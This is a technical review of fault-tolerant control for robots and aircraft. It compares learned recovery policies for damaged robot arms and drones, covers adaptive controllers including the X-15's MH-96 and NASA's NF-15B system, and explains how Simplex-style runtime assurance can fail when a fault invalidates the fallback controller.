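| More resistance at higher speed | 45.8 | 55.6 | 67.8 |
| More friction | 40.6 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Partial loss of strength | 44.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Restricted range | 32.7 | 54.7 | 48.2 |

When a joint locks partway through the task, the arm works normally until then, which helps explain why all three success rates are higher. CAPABLE still added 22 points, although it had trained only on joints locked from the start.

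It did not beat the plain encoder when the joint lost part of its strength or range. The difference for lost strength is small enough to be chance, but the difference for restricted range is larger. Khoshnazar and colleagues point out that a lock stops almost all movement, while a weak motor only reduces it. A joint with a restricted range moves normally until it reaches its new limit, so its record may show nothing unusual until the arm is stuck. Training on weak motors and restricted ranges might improve these results.

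In another experiment, the researchers trained the system six times, each time leaving a different joint out of the training faults, and tested it on eight tasks. When the omitted joint was locked, CAPABLE succeeded in 67.0 percent of runs on average, compared with 42.4 percent for the plain encoder.

CAPABLE succeeded in 56.2 percent of runs with the second joint locked, which is hard to reconcile with other studies. Jo and colleagues had no successes with that joint locked on 40 LIBERO tasks, using two base models, one of them a version of the model that CAPABLE corrects. CAPABLE's particular design can't fully explain the difference, because the plain encoder also succeeded in 39.4 percent of runs. CAPABLE's eight tasks may need less vertical movement, or the joint may have locked at a more favourable angle. Running both systems on the same tasks with the same locks would resolve this.

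### The trials on a real arm

Khoshnazar and colleagues then tested CAPABLE and the plain encoder on a real Franka Panda arm. They trained both in a simulated copy of the workspace and did no further training on the real robot. Each system had ten attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Locked joint | Plain history encoder | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | First | 5 | 9 |
| Put an object in a drawer | Third, never failed in training | 4 | 7 |
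| Rearrange objects | Seventh | 4 | 8 |

CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the plain encoder in 13. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time. The differences within single tasks are too small to rule out chance.

The researchers created the faults in software by holding the joint's target at the angle it had when the fault began. The motor, brake and angle sensor kept working. They chose this method because physically blocking the joint could trigger the arm's protective reaction. A real jam might also trigger it, stopping the arm before the learned correction had any effect. To finish its task after a jam, a robot would need a protective system that lets it keep moving.

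### Two other models for damaged arms

J-PARC improved success rates less than CAPABLE did, but the two were tested on different tasks. With one of the arm's seven joints locked, J-PARC raised the average success rate from about 48 to 55 percent on one base model and from 42 to 47 percent on another. It also helped with faults it had not trained on. When Jo and colleagues increased one joint's friction 150-fold, J-PARC raised the average from 61.4 to 66.6 percent on the first model. It hardly changed success rates when the arm had no fault.

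Part of J-PARC's improvement came from a correction based only on the current state and commands. For the five joints used in training, this correction raised success from 66.7 percent to 71.1 percent. Adding the network's estimate of the fault raised it to 72.3 percent, and adding the history of commands and corrections raised it to 76.2 percent. Jo and colleagues ran each test with a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little. On a real arm with one of two joints locked, the uncorrected model failed in every trial and J-PARC succeeded in most.

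No study has compared J-PARC and CAPABLE directly. Khoshnazar and colleagues left J-PARC out of their comparison because it had neither peer-reviewed results nor public code.

Arslan and Erkent's model shows that training for some faults can make a policy worse at others. They reduced the strength and range of one joint at a time by 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. With a 30 percent loss in the shoulder, their model succeeded in 89 percent of runs, compared with 45 percent for the original model. With a 50 percent loss in the elbow, it succeeded in 34 percent, compared with 0 for the original. But with a 30 percent loss in the last joint, it succeeded in 71 percent, while the original succeeded in every run.

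Averaged over all 28 combinations of joint and severity, success fell from 69 to 67 percent. Arslan and Erkent attribute the losses to training data that lacked examples of the original model working with joint damage it could already handle. They tested the original model in only 40 runs per combination and their own in 100, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Since the system has to know which joint is damaged anyway, designers could use the new model only for the joints where it does better and the original for the rest. Based on these results, that would raise the average to about 73 percent. The designers would have to confirm the gain in new runs, because choosing the better model for each joint after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit.

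### Stuck control surfaces on an aircraft

Marquis and Farhood compared their hypernetwork design with a plain network that takes the same six numbers describing the fault as extra inputs. Both controllers had to keep the simulated aircraft on a curved path in wind.

Two controllers that perform similarly on familiar faults can differ greatly on a new one. With the rudder stuck at one angle, the aircraft's largest distance from the path in each flight averaged 11.6 metres for the plain network and 9.6 metres for the best hypernetwork design. When the researchers made the rudder jump repeatedly between angles, which had never happened in training, the averages rose to 79.4 and 18.7 metres, and the worst errors in any flight were 160 and 27 metres.

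Small changes to the network also had large effects. One version of the hypernetwork has a setting that determines how many independent adjustments it can make to each layer of the controller. With the jumping rudder, settings of 32 and 64 gave average maximum errors of about 22 and 20 metres, but a setting of 48 gave more than 150 metres. Engineers who change such a setting should repeat all their fault tests, even if the values on either side worked well.

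Marquis and Farhood did not include a classical controller because they were studying how best to give a learned policy information about a fault. Their results therefore don't show whether learning was the better choice for this aircraft.

### A quadcopter with a missing propeller

In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) trained controllers to keep a simulated quadcopter at its altitude after it loses one propeller. They started with dynamic programming, which here means trying the available actions in the model at each step and keeping the one with the highest value. At first the aircraft spun faster and faster and could not hold its altitude.

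To train a controller for a quadrotor that has lost a propeller, the researchers switched between two rewards. While the quadrotor spins at less than 10 radians per second, the controller earns reward for staying near the target altitude. Above that speed, it earns reward for slowing the spin. The trained controller briefly shuts down two rotors and runs the one opposite the missing propeller at full speed. This slows the spin but loses some height, which the quadrotor then regains. The researchers thus specified much of the recovery in advance through the reward.

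The second controller, a neural network trained by trial and error, needed more than 130,000 simulated flights of up to 170 seconds each, a total of up to eight months of flying time. It stayed in the air for about 170 seconds, but the flights ended then, so the result doesn't show how long it could have kept flying. For dynamic programming, Habib and colleagues report a flight time of 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) in their results but up to 10 minutes in their conclusion.

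Some flights also started with the aircraft tilted by 20 degrees or moving at 5 metres per second. The aircraft started at a height of 100 metres and stayed between 90 and 102 metres, but it drifted sideways by as much as 15 metres. A controller like this could prevent an immediate fall in open space, but the drift would be dangerous near buildings.

The simulation ignores air resistance on the aircraft's body. In Mueller and D'Andrea's real flights, air resistance limited the spin, so the learned manoeuvre may partly solve a problem that is less severe in real flight. Habib and colleagues have not yet compared their controllers with classical ones or tested them on a real quadcopter. For a missing propeller, the pre-specified approach has much stronger evidence.

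### Learned and model-predictive control with weakened rotors

*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (Mandralis, Murray and Gharib, 2025) compares a learned controller with a classical one on a flying robot that turns into a ground vehicle. As the robot lands, it tilts its four rotors outwards so that it comes down on its wheels. The rotors' full thrust is twice the robot's weight, so at a tilt of 60 degrees they can only just hold the robot up and have no thrust left to correct errors.

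The classical method was model-predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the robot to plan the next two seconds of movement, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. The learned policy directly commands the four rotors and the speed of the tilt. It was trained in simulation in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The simulation varied the rotors' strength by up to 20 percent, but always by the same proportion for all four.

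For the fault test, the researchers multiplied the thrusts of the four simulated rotors by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1. They then pushed the robot sideways with different forces as it landed. The learned policy recovered from many of the pushes, while the model-predictive controller failed after almost all of them.

However, neither the model-predictive controller nor the learned policy was given a description of the fault. The controller kept planning with a model in which all four rotors had normal, equal thrust and the motors responded instantly, although the simulation included a lag. The learned policy had been trained with varying thrust, motor lag and delayed measurements. The test therefore compared a policy trained to handle model errors with a planner that used an incorrect model.

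Mandralis and colleagues expect that the model-predictive controller would do much better if it received an estimate of the damage, which an earlier fault-tolerant version for quadcopters does receive. It could then plan with accurate limits. The four damaged rotors provide at most 91 percent of the normal thrust, so the robot can support its weight only up to a tilt of about 57 degrees.

The fault was also mild, and the researchers tested it only in simulation. With healthy rotors, both controllers landed the real robot. The learned policy touched down at 0.5 metres per second and the model-predictive controller at 1.0, but the learned policy made the robot rock more from side to side. In simulated landings without a fault, the learned policy handled small and moderate pushes better, while the model-predictive controller was better with the largest ones.

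A fairer test would first give both controllers the four thrust factors, then repeat the landings with factors estimated in flight. The first comparison would show whether the learned policy is still better when the planner has a correct model. The second would show how much the planner's performance depends on a good diagnosis.

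## Adjusting the controller while the fault is in progress

The planner in Mandralis and colleagues' test kept using a model that no longer matched the damaged robot. One remedy is online adaptation, in which the controller changes while the machine is running.

CAPABLE updates its estimate of what each joint can do from the latest movements, but the weights that turn those movements into a correction stay fixed after training, so engineers can test it as a single function. Online adaptation instead changes the controller's parameters while the machine runs. The response then also depends on how the parameters have changed since the machine started, so engineers have to test the rule that changes them. The advantage is that the controller can adjust to a fault that nobody included in training.

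Wafi's 2026 drone design adapts only the fault estimate. The controller gains and the yaw policy's weights stay fixed.

### A reference model and an update rule

Model-reference adaptive control changes the parameters until the machine moves like a reference model, an equation for how it should respond. For the single joint used earlier, let r be the wanted speed and v_m the model's speed:

rate of change of v_m = 5 (r − v_m)

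The real joint accelerates at g u, where u = k (r − v) is the command and g is again the fraction of the motor's strength that remains. The joint follows the model exactly if k equals 5/g, which gives the earlier gains of 5 for a healthy motor and 12.5 for one at 40 percent strength.

The controller doesn't know g, but it can calculate the tracking error e = v − v_m and use it to adjust the gain:

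rate of change of k = −γ e (r − v)

The constant γ sets how fast the controller learns. Suppose the target speed r is 1 radian per second, the model has reached 0.5, and the weakened joint's speed v is only 0.3. The tracking error is −0.2 and r − v is 0.7, so with γ = 50 the gain rises at 50 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7 per second. The controller makes this adjustment without a separate module to diagnose the weak motor.

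For a machine with many states and actuators, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, use the standard form of this law:

rate of change of θ = −Γ ω eᵀ P B sign(Λ)

Here θ holds the adjustable parameters, Γ the learning rates, and ω the signals that the parameters multiply, such as r − v for the joint. The vector e holds the tracking errors, and B again describes the effect of each command. Engineers calculate the matrix P from the reference model. Λ is the unknown fraction of its strength that each actuator retains, but the law uses only the sign of Λ, which is the direction in which a command pushes.

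### What the stability proof assumes

To prove that such a system is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and never grows. For the joint, one such function is

V = ½ e² + g (k − 5/g)² / (2γ)

The tracking error e changes at a rate of −5e + g (k − 5/g)(r − v), so the first part of V changes at −5e² + g (k − 5/g) e (r − v). Under the update rule, the second part changes at −g (k − 5/g) e (r − v), which cancels the last term. V therefore changes at −5e² and never increases, even though g is unknown.

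If the motor drops to 40 percent while k is 5 and the tracking error is zero, V starts at 0.225. The proof guarantees that k never exceeds 20 and the tracking error never exceeds 0.67 radians per second. For a joint that normally turns at 1 radian per second, an error that large could still put the hand through the front of the drawer. The proof also doesn't show that k reaches 12.5. Once the joint is turning at the wanted speed, r − v is zero and k stops changing, even if it hasn't reached 12.5.

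The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Some constant gain makes the joint match the model, which is false if the motor is dead.
- The direction of the motor's push is known.
- The motor's strength stays constant after the fault.
- The measurements are exact and arrive without delay.
- The motor receives the full command.

### How a saturated motor can start an oscillation

Real motors have limits, so suppose the joint can't carry out commands above 2 radians per second squared. When the wanted speed jumps from 0 to 1, the controller commands 5, the motor receives 2, and at 40 percent strength it delivers 0.8. The reference model gets close to the wanted speed within half a second, but the joint takes more than a second.

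The update rule raises the gain from 5 to about 17 because of this lag, although the motor is already at its limit. A second speed change of the same size raises the gain to about 30. As calculated earlier, g k must stay below 10 if measurements arrive one step late. With the new gain, g k is 12, so the joint begins to oscillate.

By then the reference model has settled at the wanted speed. The tracking error equals v − r, and the update rule becomes

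rate of change of k = γ (r − v)²

which is never negative. Each swing therefore raises the gain further. The motor's limit stops the swings from growing forever, and the result is a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a roughly constant size.

Dydek and colleagues' design limits how the controller's parameters change in two ways. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from the part of the command that the actuator could not deliver, and leaves that error out of the parameter update. The update law also includes a term that pulls the parameters back once they exceed a preset size. Designers must therefore know in advance the actuators' limits and how large the parameters may need to become.

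### The X-15's self-adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a strong effect during the descent. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gain to compensate for the difference.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's MH-96 controller worked. The controller had a reference model for pitch and roll, and multiplied the difference between the model's rotation rate and the aircraft's by a variable gain. It raised this gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, a sign that the system was close to instability. A gain changer then measured the size of the tremor and kept it below a preset level. The controller therefore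 adjusted the gain based on the tremor rather than the tracking error, and the design had no proof of stability.

The method worked well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots found the aircraft easier to control outside the atmosphere and during re-entry than the two aircraft with fixed gains. The method also compensated for failed components. The MH-96 had two electronic channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other was meant to supply the missing gain. Two lasting failures affected the system's performance in flight, and pilots noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more that had not affected it. Because compensation can hide a fault, a crew may begin the next manoeuvre with less in reserve than they think.

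The gain changer could also make serious errors. The control surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. A command that swings 10 degrees either way once a second requires a peak speed of 63 degrees per second, so the surface falls behind and its corrections arrive late. Large commands from the pilot also saturated the electronics, which hid the small tremor that the gain changer was supposed to measure. The gain changer then raised the gain past the stable limit, and the surfaces began to oscillate at their maximum speed.

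The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no control authority for roll. On two flights, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the X-15 flight on which Major Michael Adams died. Times below are in minutes and seconds after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft.

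| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:33 | Adams begins a planned rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its highest point, at about 80 kilometres |
| 2:58 | He switches to direct manual control of the small steering rockets |
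| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, driving the surfaces to their limits |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin. The order of events therefore only partly supports the common account of the crash, in which the adaptive controller destroyed the aircraft. Dydek and colleagues, for instance, conclude that the crash exposed the MH-96's lack of a stability proof.

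Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance triggered the accident. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment's equipment before it went on the aircraft. The disturbance left Adams without reliable control, and he probably could not recognise the problem. His attitude display had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he responded to it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and heard him report warning lights, but kept telling him that the flight looked good. The analysis finds that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted the flight.

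The adaptive system still contributed heavily to the outcome. Its design let an internal failure interfere with the pilot's control, and engineers already knew it could oscillate near maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from the oscillating surfaces. They say Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

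NASA's 1971 report explains the final seconds slightly differently. It says the saturated system could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, which continued until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. In both accounts, the MH-96 removed whatever chance of recovery remained after the spin. Neither establishes that an X-15 with fixed gains would have recovered from the dive.

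*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also traces the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, which affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal accident of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA still uses the idea. According to its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

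Dydek and colleagues compared their own modern controller with their reconstruction of the MH-96 in a simulated flight where the right tail surface loses 80 percent of its effectiveness after 80 seconds. The reconstruction lost control, while their controller completed the flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern design.

The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. The real disturbance was intermittent and ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, and the simulation leaves out the misread display. The actuator model limits how far a surface can move but not how fast, although the speed limit was central to the real oscillation. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and included a well-designed conventional controller. A run with that conventional part alone would have shown how much the adaptation contributed.

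### Learning on an F-15 with simulated failures

NASA later tested online adaptation in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, using a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The version described here first flew in early 2006. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the control-surface movements needed to follow a reference model. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections.

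Each network was a weighted sum of its inputs, such as commands and the angle of the oncoming air. The system changed each weight eighty times a second, in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by that weight's input, much as in the joint's update rule. A second term shrank the weights to keep them from growing too large.

The engineers also limited the learning by setting a maximum for each weight and by adding dead zones, ranges of error within which the weights don't change. They set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they had seen in simulated manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft. Separate monitors could disengage the whole system. Bosworth reports that this happened only after very aggressive pilot inputs, and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning.

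In one set of tests, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards (small wings near the front) responded to the oncoming air. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how close the pitch control loop came to instability. The table shows how far the loop's gain could fall before the loop became unstable. It also shows the phase margin, the extra lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle. A more negative canard setting means a more severe failure.

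| Canard setting | Tolerable fall in gain, no adaptation | Same, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Same, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

At the most severe setting, adaptation more than doubled both margins. The delay the loop could tolerate rose less, from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, because the adapted loop reacts faster.

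Bosworth calculated these margins with the weights fixed at their average values during the test, but the weights did not clearly settle, especially after severe failures. When the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the gain rose further. The higher gain improved the match with the reference model but left less margin against fast oscillations.

Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the learning rule, or making the reference model less demanding after a failure. A less demanding model could help with the weakened joint, because a model that never accelerates faster than 0.8 radians per second squared would give the joint a target it can follow, and nothing would drive the gain up during saturation.

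### Why adaptation made roll control worse

In the other set of tests, the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that supply most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots fly in close formation with another aircraft and rate the handling on a scale from 1, the best, to 10. These are the ratings for holding a precise position:

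| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 |

Both pilots rated the healthy aircraft 2. Pilot A's rating for the first failure improved from 5 to 3 without any change in the controller, because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. This left less room for the adaptation to improve his rating.

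Adaptation made the pitch response quicker, and in one test it reduced unwanted rolling by about 30 percent. But pilot B twice encountered a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed responses reinforce each other.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft to find the cause. One weight in the pitch network reduced the unwanted pitching during roll commands but distorted the roll response. Increasing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 would have restored normal roll. That weight hardly changed during the task because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but might also have made it adapt to harmless errors on a healthy aircraft.

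Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found that the choice of inputs caused a further problem. The networks ran on a separate computer, which delayed their corrections by 50 to 60 milliseconds. Their inputs included the output of the conventional error controller, which depends on the same tracking error as the learning signal. That output and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight on that input in one direction, as (r − v)² does in the joint example. The delay caused errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing, and the resulting oscillation made it grow faster.

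A Lyapunov proof showed that the system's errors and weights would stay within bounds, but it did not rule out oscillations within those bounds large enough to spoil a pilot's control.

Burken and colleagues removed the troublesome input, slowed the learning and added a term that lets the weights decay. They also redesigned the yaw controller and replaced the separate dead zones for individual inputs with one for each axis, so that the weights for an axis learn together. They report that in further flights with a failed control surface, the new version performed significantly better than both the earlier one and the controller without adaptation.

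## Backing a learned recovery with a verified controller

In NASA's F-15 tests, monitors could disengage the learning system and leave the conventional controller flying the aircraft. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor lets an unverified controller, such as a neural network, run the machine but switches to a verified fallback controller when safety is about to be lost. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the neural network. However, their proof usually assumes that the machine is in working order, which is no longer true once a component has failed.

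### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove the same for a faster one. They run the fast program under a time limit and allow it to rearrange the list but not to add, change or delete items. A simple check then shows whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

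It may be impossible to check whether a command to a moving machine is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple fallback controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. A Simplex system therefore has three parts: an advanced controller, which normally runs the machine and could be a learned recovery policy; a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify; and a decision module that determines which of the two controls the actuators.

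*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the advanced controller does. If the arm is damaged, a learned policy might still try to finish putting the plate in the drawer, while the fallback only brakes and holds the plate still.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

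### The switching rule

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. If x is the current state, u is the advanced controller's command and f(x, u) is the state one decision period later, then the rule is:

keep the advanced controller if f(x, u) is in R, otherwise switch to the fallback

The decision module has to look one period ahead because it can't intervene again until then. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to do this. The module can simulate the next period, compute every state the machine could reach in that period, or shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one period and switch at the smaller boundary.

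Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. The fallback cuts the throttle at once and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the brakes take 0.4 seconds to act. To stop, it needs

20 × 0.4 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 41.3 metres

The switch has to come slightly earlier. If the module decides ten times a second and the advanced controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second before the next decision. The fallback needs 42.1 metres to stop from that speed, so the advanced controller can keep control only while the obstacle is at least 44.1 metres away.

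Designers usually want to switch to the verified controller as late as they safely can, so that the advanced controller stays useful. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching rule from a barrier certificate, a function used to prove that the system can't cross from safe states into unsafe ones. In simulations of a microgrid (a small local electricity network), the system switched only a short time before a violation would have become unavoidable. The system also stayed safe when the researchers manipulated the neural controller's inputs to mislead it. However, a late switch leaves little margin if the machine turns out to be weaker than the proof assumed.

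### When a fault invalidates the fallback

Suppose a fault halves the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared. The fallback now needs

20 × 0.4 + 20² / (2 × 3) = 74.7 metres

If the module still switches at 41.3 metres, the car travels 8 metres before the brakes act and then brakes over the remaining 33.3. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3), or about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres an hour). The decision module and the fallback both behaved as the engineers had proved they would, but the engineers had assumed healthy brakes in their proof.

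Changing the switch point after diagnosing the fault may not help. If the brakes weaken when the obstacle is 60 metres away, the car is already too close to stop, even with an immediate and perfect diagnosis. Every tenth of a second spent detecting the fault adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

Simplex protects a machine from errors in the advanced controller, but it may not protect against a failed brake, because both controllers depend on the brake. A faulty sensor causes a similar problem if the decision module and the fallback both use its readings. The fault that makes a learned recovery necessary can therefore invalidate the proof for the fallback.

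In Sha's account, the simple controller has to work despite every fault in the fault model, which is the set of faults the engineers considered. The Boeing 777 also has redundant equipment as separate protection against hardware faults.

Recent designs similarly depend on healthy actuators. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a fixed linear controller to back up a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The backup takes over when a predicted angle exceeds a threshold. The designers set this threshold below the angle at which the backup's command would reach the actuator's limit, which is the largest possible command divided by the controller's gain. With a limit of 10 newtons and a gain of 50 newtons per radian, that angle is 0.2 radians, and the threshold might be 0.15. If a fault halves the limit, the angle falls to 0.1 radians, so the backup is already at full force when it takes over.

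*Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly bases its guarantee on a backup controller whose commands stay within the actuators' limits. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) bounds the risk from unsafe proposals but leaves engineers to establish the fallback's safety at design time. In both cases, the engineers' proof has to cover the damaged machine before the fault occurs.

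### Keeping the fallback valid

One remedy is to give the fallback its own hardware. Sha proposes putting it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so that it keeps working if the main computer's operating system crashes. This protects against computing faults but not against weak brakes. A separate emergency brake would help, but the system must switch to the fallback early enough for that brake to stop the car. If the brake can slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the fallback needs 108 metres. The two brakes must also not share a power supply or any other part whose failure could disable both.

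Engineers can also verify a fallback controller for each fault on their list. Let R_f be the set of states from which the fallback for fault f can keep the damaged machine safe. Before anything fails, the machine must stay in states where, if any fault f on the list occurred, it would still be in R_f after detecting the fault and switching to the fallback. The car could keep at least 74.7 metres from obstacles, plus the distance it travels during detection. Or it could slow down to 14.6 metres per second, at which half-strength brakes need only 41.3 metres to stop it.

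*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shows how a system might store several controllers for this purpose. The researchers analyze each controller's stability and safety in advance, and the system uses the results during operation to calculate the states from which that controller can recover. The approach kept the system safe in simulation, but on real hardware the researchers had to add safety margins, by changing how far ahead the system predicts, because the model omitted some effects. They set these margins by tuning, and suggest that the verification instead include wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits, all of which faults can change.

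Storing several fallbacks also makes the choice of fallback depend on the diagnosis. If the system can't tell two faults apart, it needs a fallback that works for both, or it has to use the more cautious of the two switch points.

Another approach is to limit how much the learned controller can change the fallback's commands. Suppose the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared and a learned correction can alter this by at most 0.5. The car then brakes at 5.5 or more and stops within 44.4 metres, so the learned correction can stay active without voiding the proof. If a fault halves the braking, the guaranteed deceleration falls to 2.5 and the distance grows to 88 metres. The limit restricts the harm the learned correction can do but doesn't compensate for the fault. CAPABLE also keeps its correction small, but this gives no comparable guarantee because the model being corrected is unverified.

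Some fallbacks need no working actuator at all. A spacecraft near a space station, for instance, can sometimes switch off its thrusters and drift safely. Suppose the station is in a circular orbit and turns around the Earth at n radians per second. A craft directly above it at height h, with no vertical speed relative to it, drifts around it in an ellipse if it moves backwards relative to the station at

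2 n h

With one orbit every 95 minutes, n is about 0.0011 radians per second, so a craft 100 metres above the station needs a relative speed of 0.22 metres per second to follow the ellipse. The ellipse never comes closer than 100 metres to the station. A decision module could let a learned controller manoeuvre as long as switching off the thrusters would leave the craft on such an ellipse.

This fallback still works if a thruster dies, but not if one sticks open. It also fails in the last metres before docking, because the craft has to head towards the station and would hit it if it drifted. At 0.1 metres per second, a craft that can decelerate at 0.01 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop, or a full metre if it has lost half its thrust. The designers then face the same problem as with the car.

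### Neural Simplex

In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until someone re-enables the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, automatically returns control to the neural network, which it retrains while the fallback is in control.

The researchers tested this approach on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and maximum braking of 1.6 metres per second squared. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. The researchers added a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another centimetre for gaps between the distance sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the network's next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It stops the rover, turns it in a clear direction and drives on. The network gets control back once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away,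 and the gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching.

While the fallback is driving, the network continues to propose commands without controlling the rover. A simulator calculates where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that the decision module would have rejected. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions:

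| Outcome | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Gave a command the fallback would have had to override | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Retraining worked better than 3 million further steps of ordinary training, probably because it concentrated on situations the rover encountered. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller in new surroundings.

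They also tested an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin automatically. The fallback stops the insulin pump, since no command can remove insulin the patient has already received. It would fail if the pump stuck open. A deliberately under-trained network triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Neither test included a component failure. If the rover's brakes dropped to half strength, it would need 0.4 metres to stop from top speed, which is its entire safety distance. Retraining would also teach the network the wrong behaviour, because the simulator would still assume full braking. Phan and colleagues plan to add methods for cases where a machine no longer behaves like its model.

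### Black-box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. The fallback can even be a neural network. It takes the advanced controller's proposed command and extends it into a plan that ends in a permanently safe state, such as standing still. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it approved.

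The proof assumes that the machine starts with a safe plan. After each step, the module has either the rest of the previous plan or a new one that it has checked, so it always has a safe plan to follow. This is true whatever the two controllers propose, as long as the module approves only safe plans.

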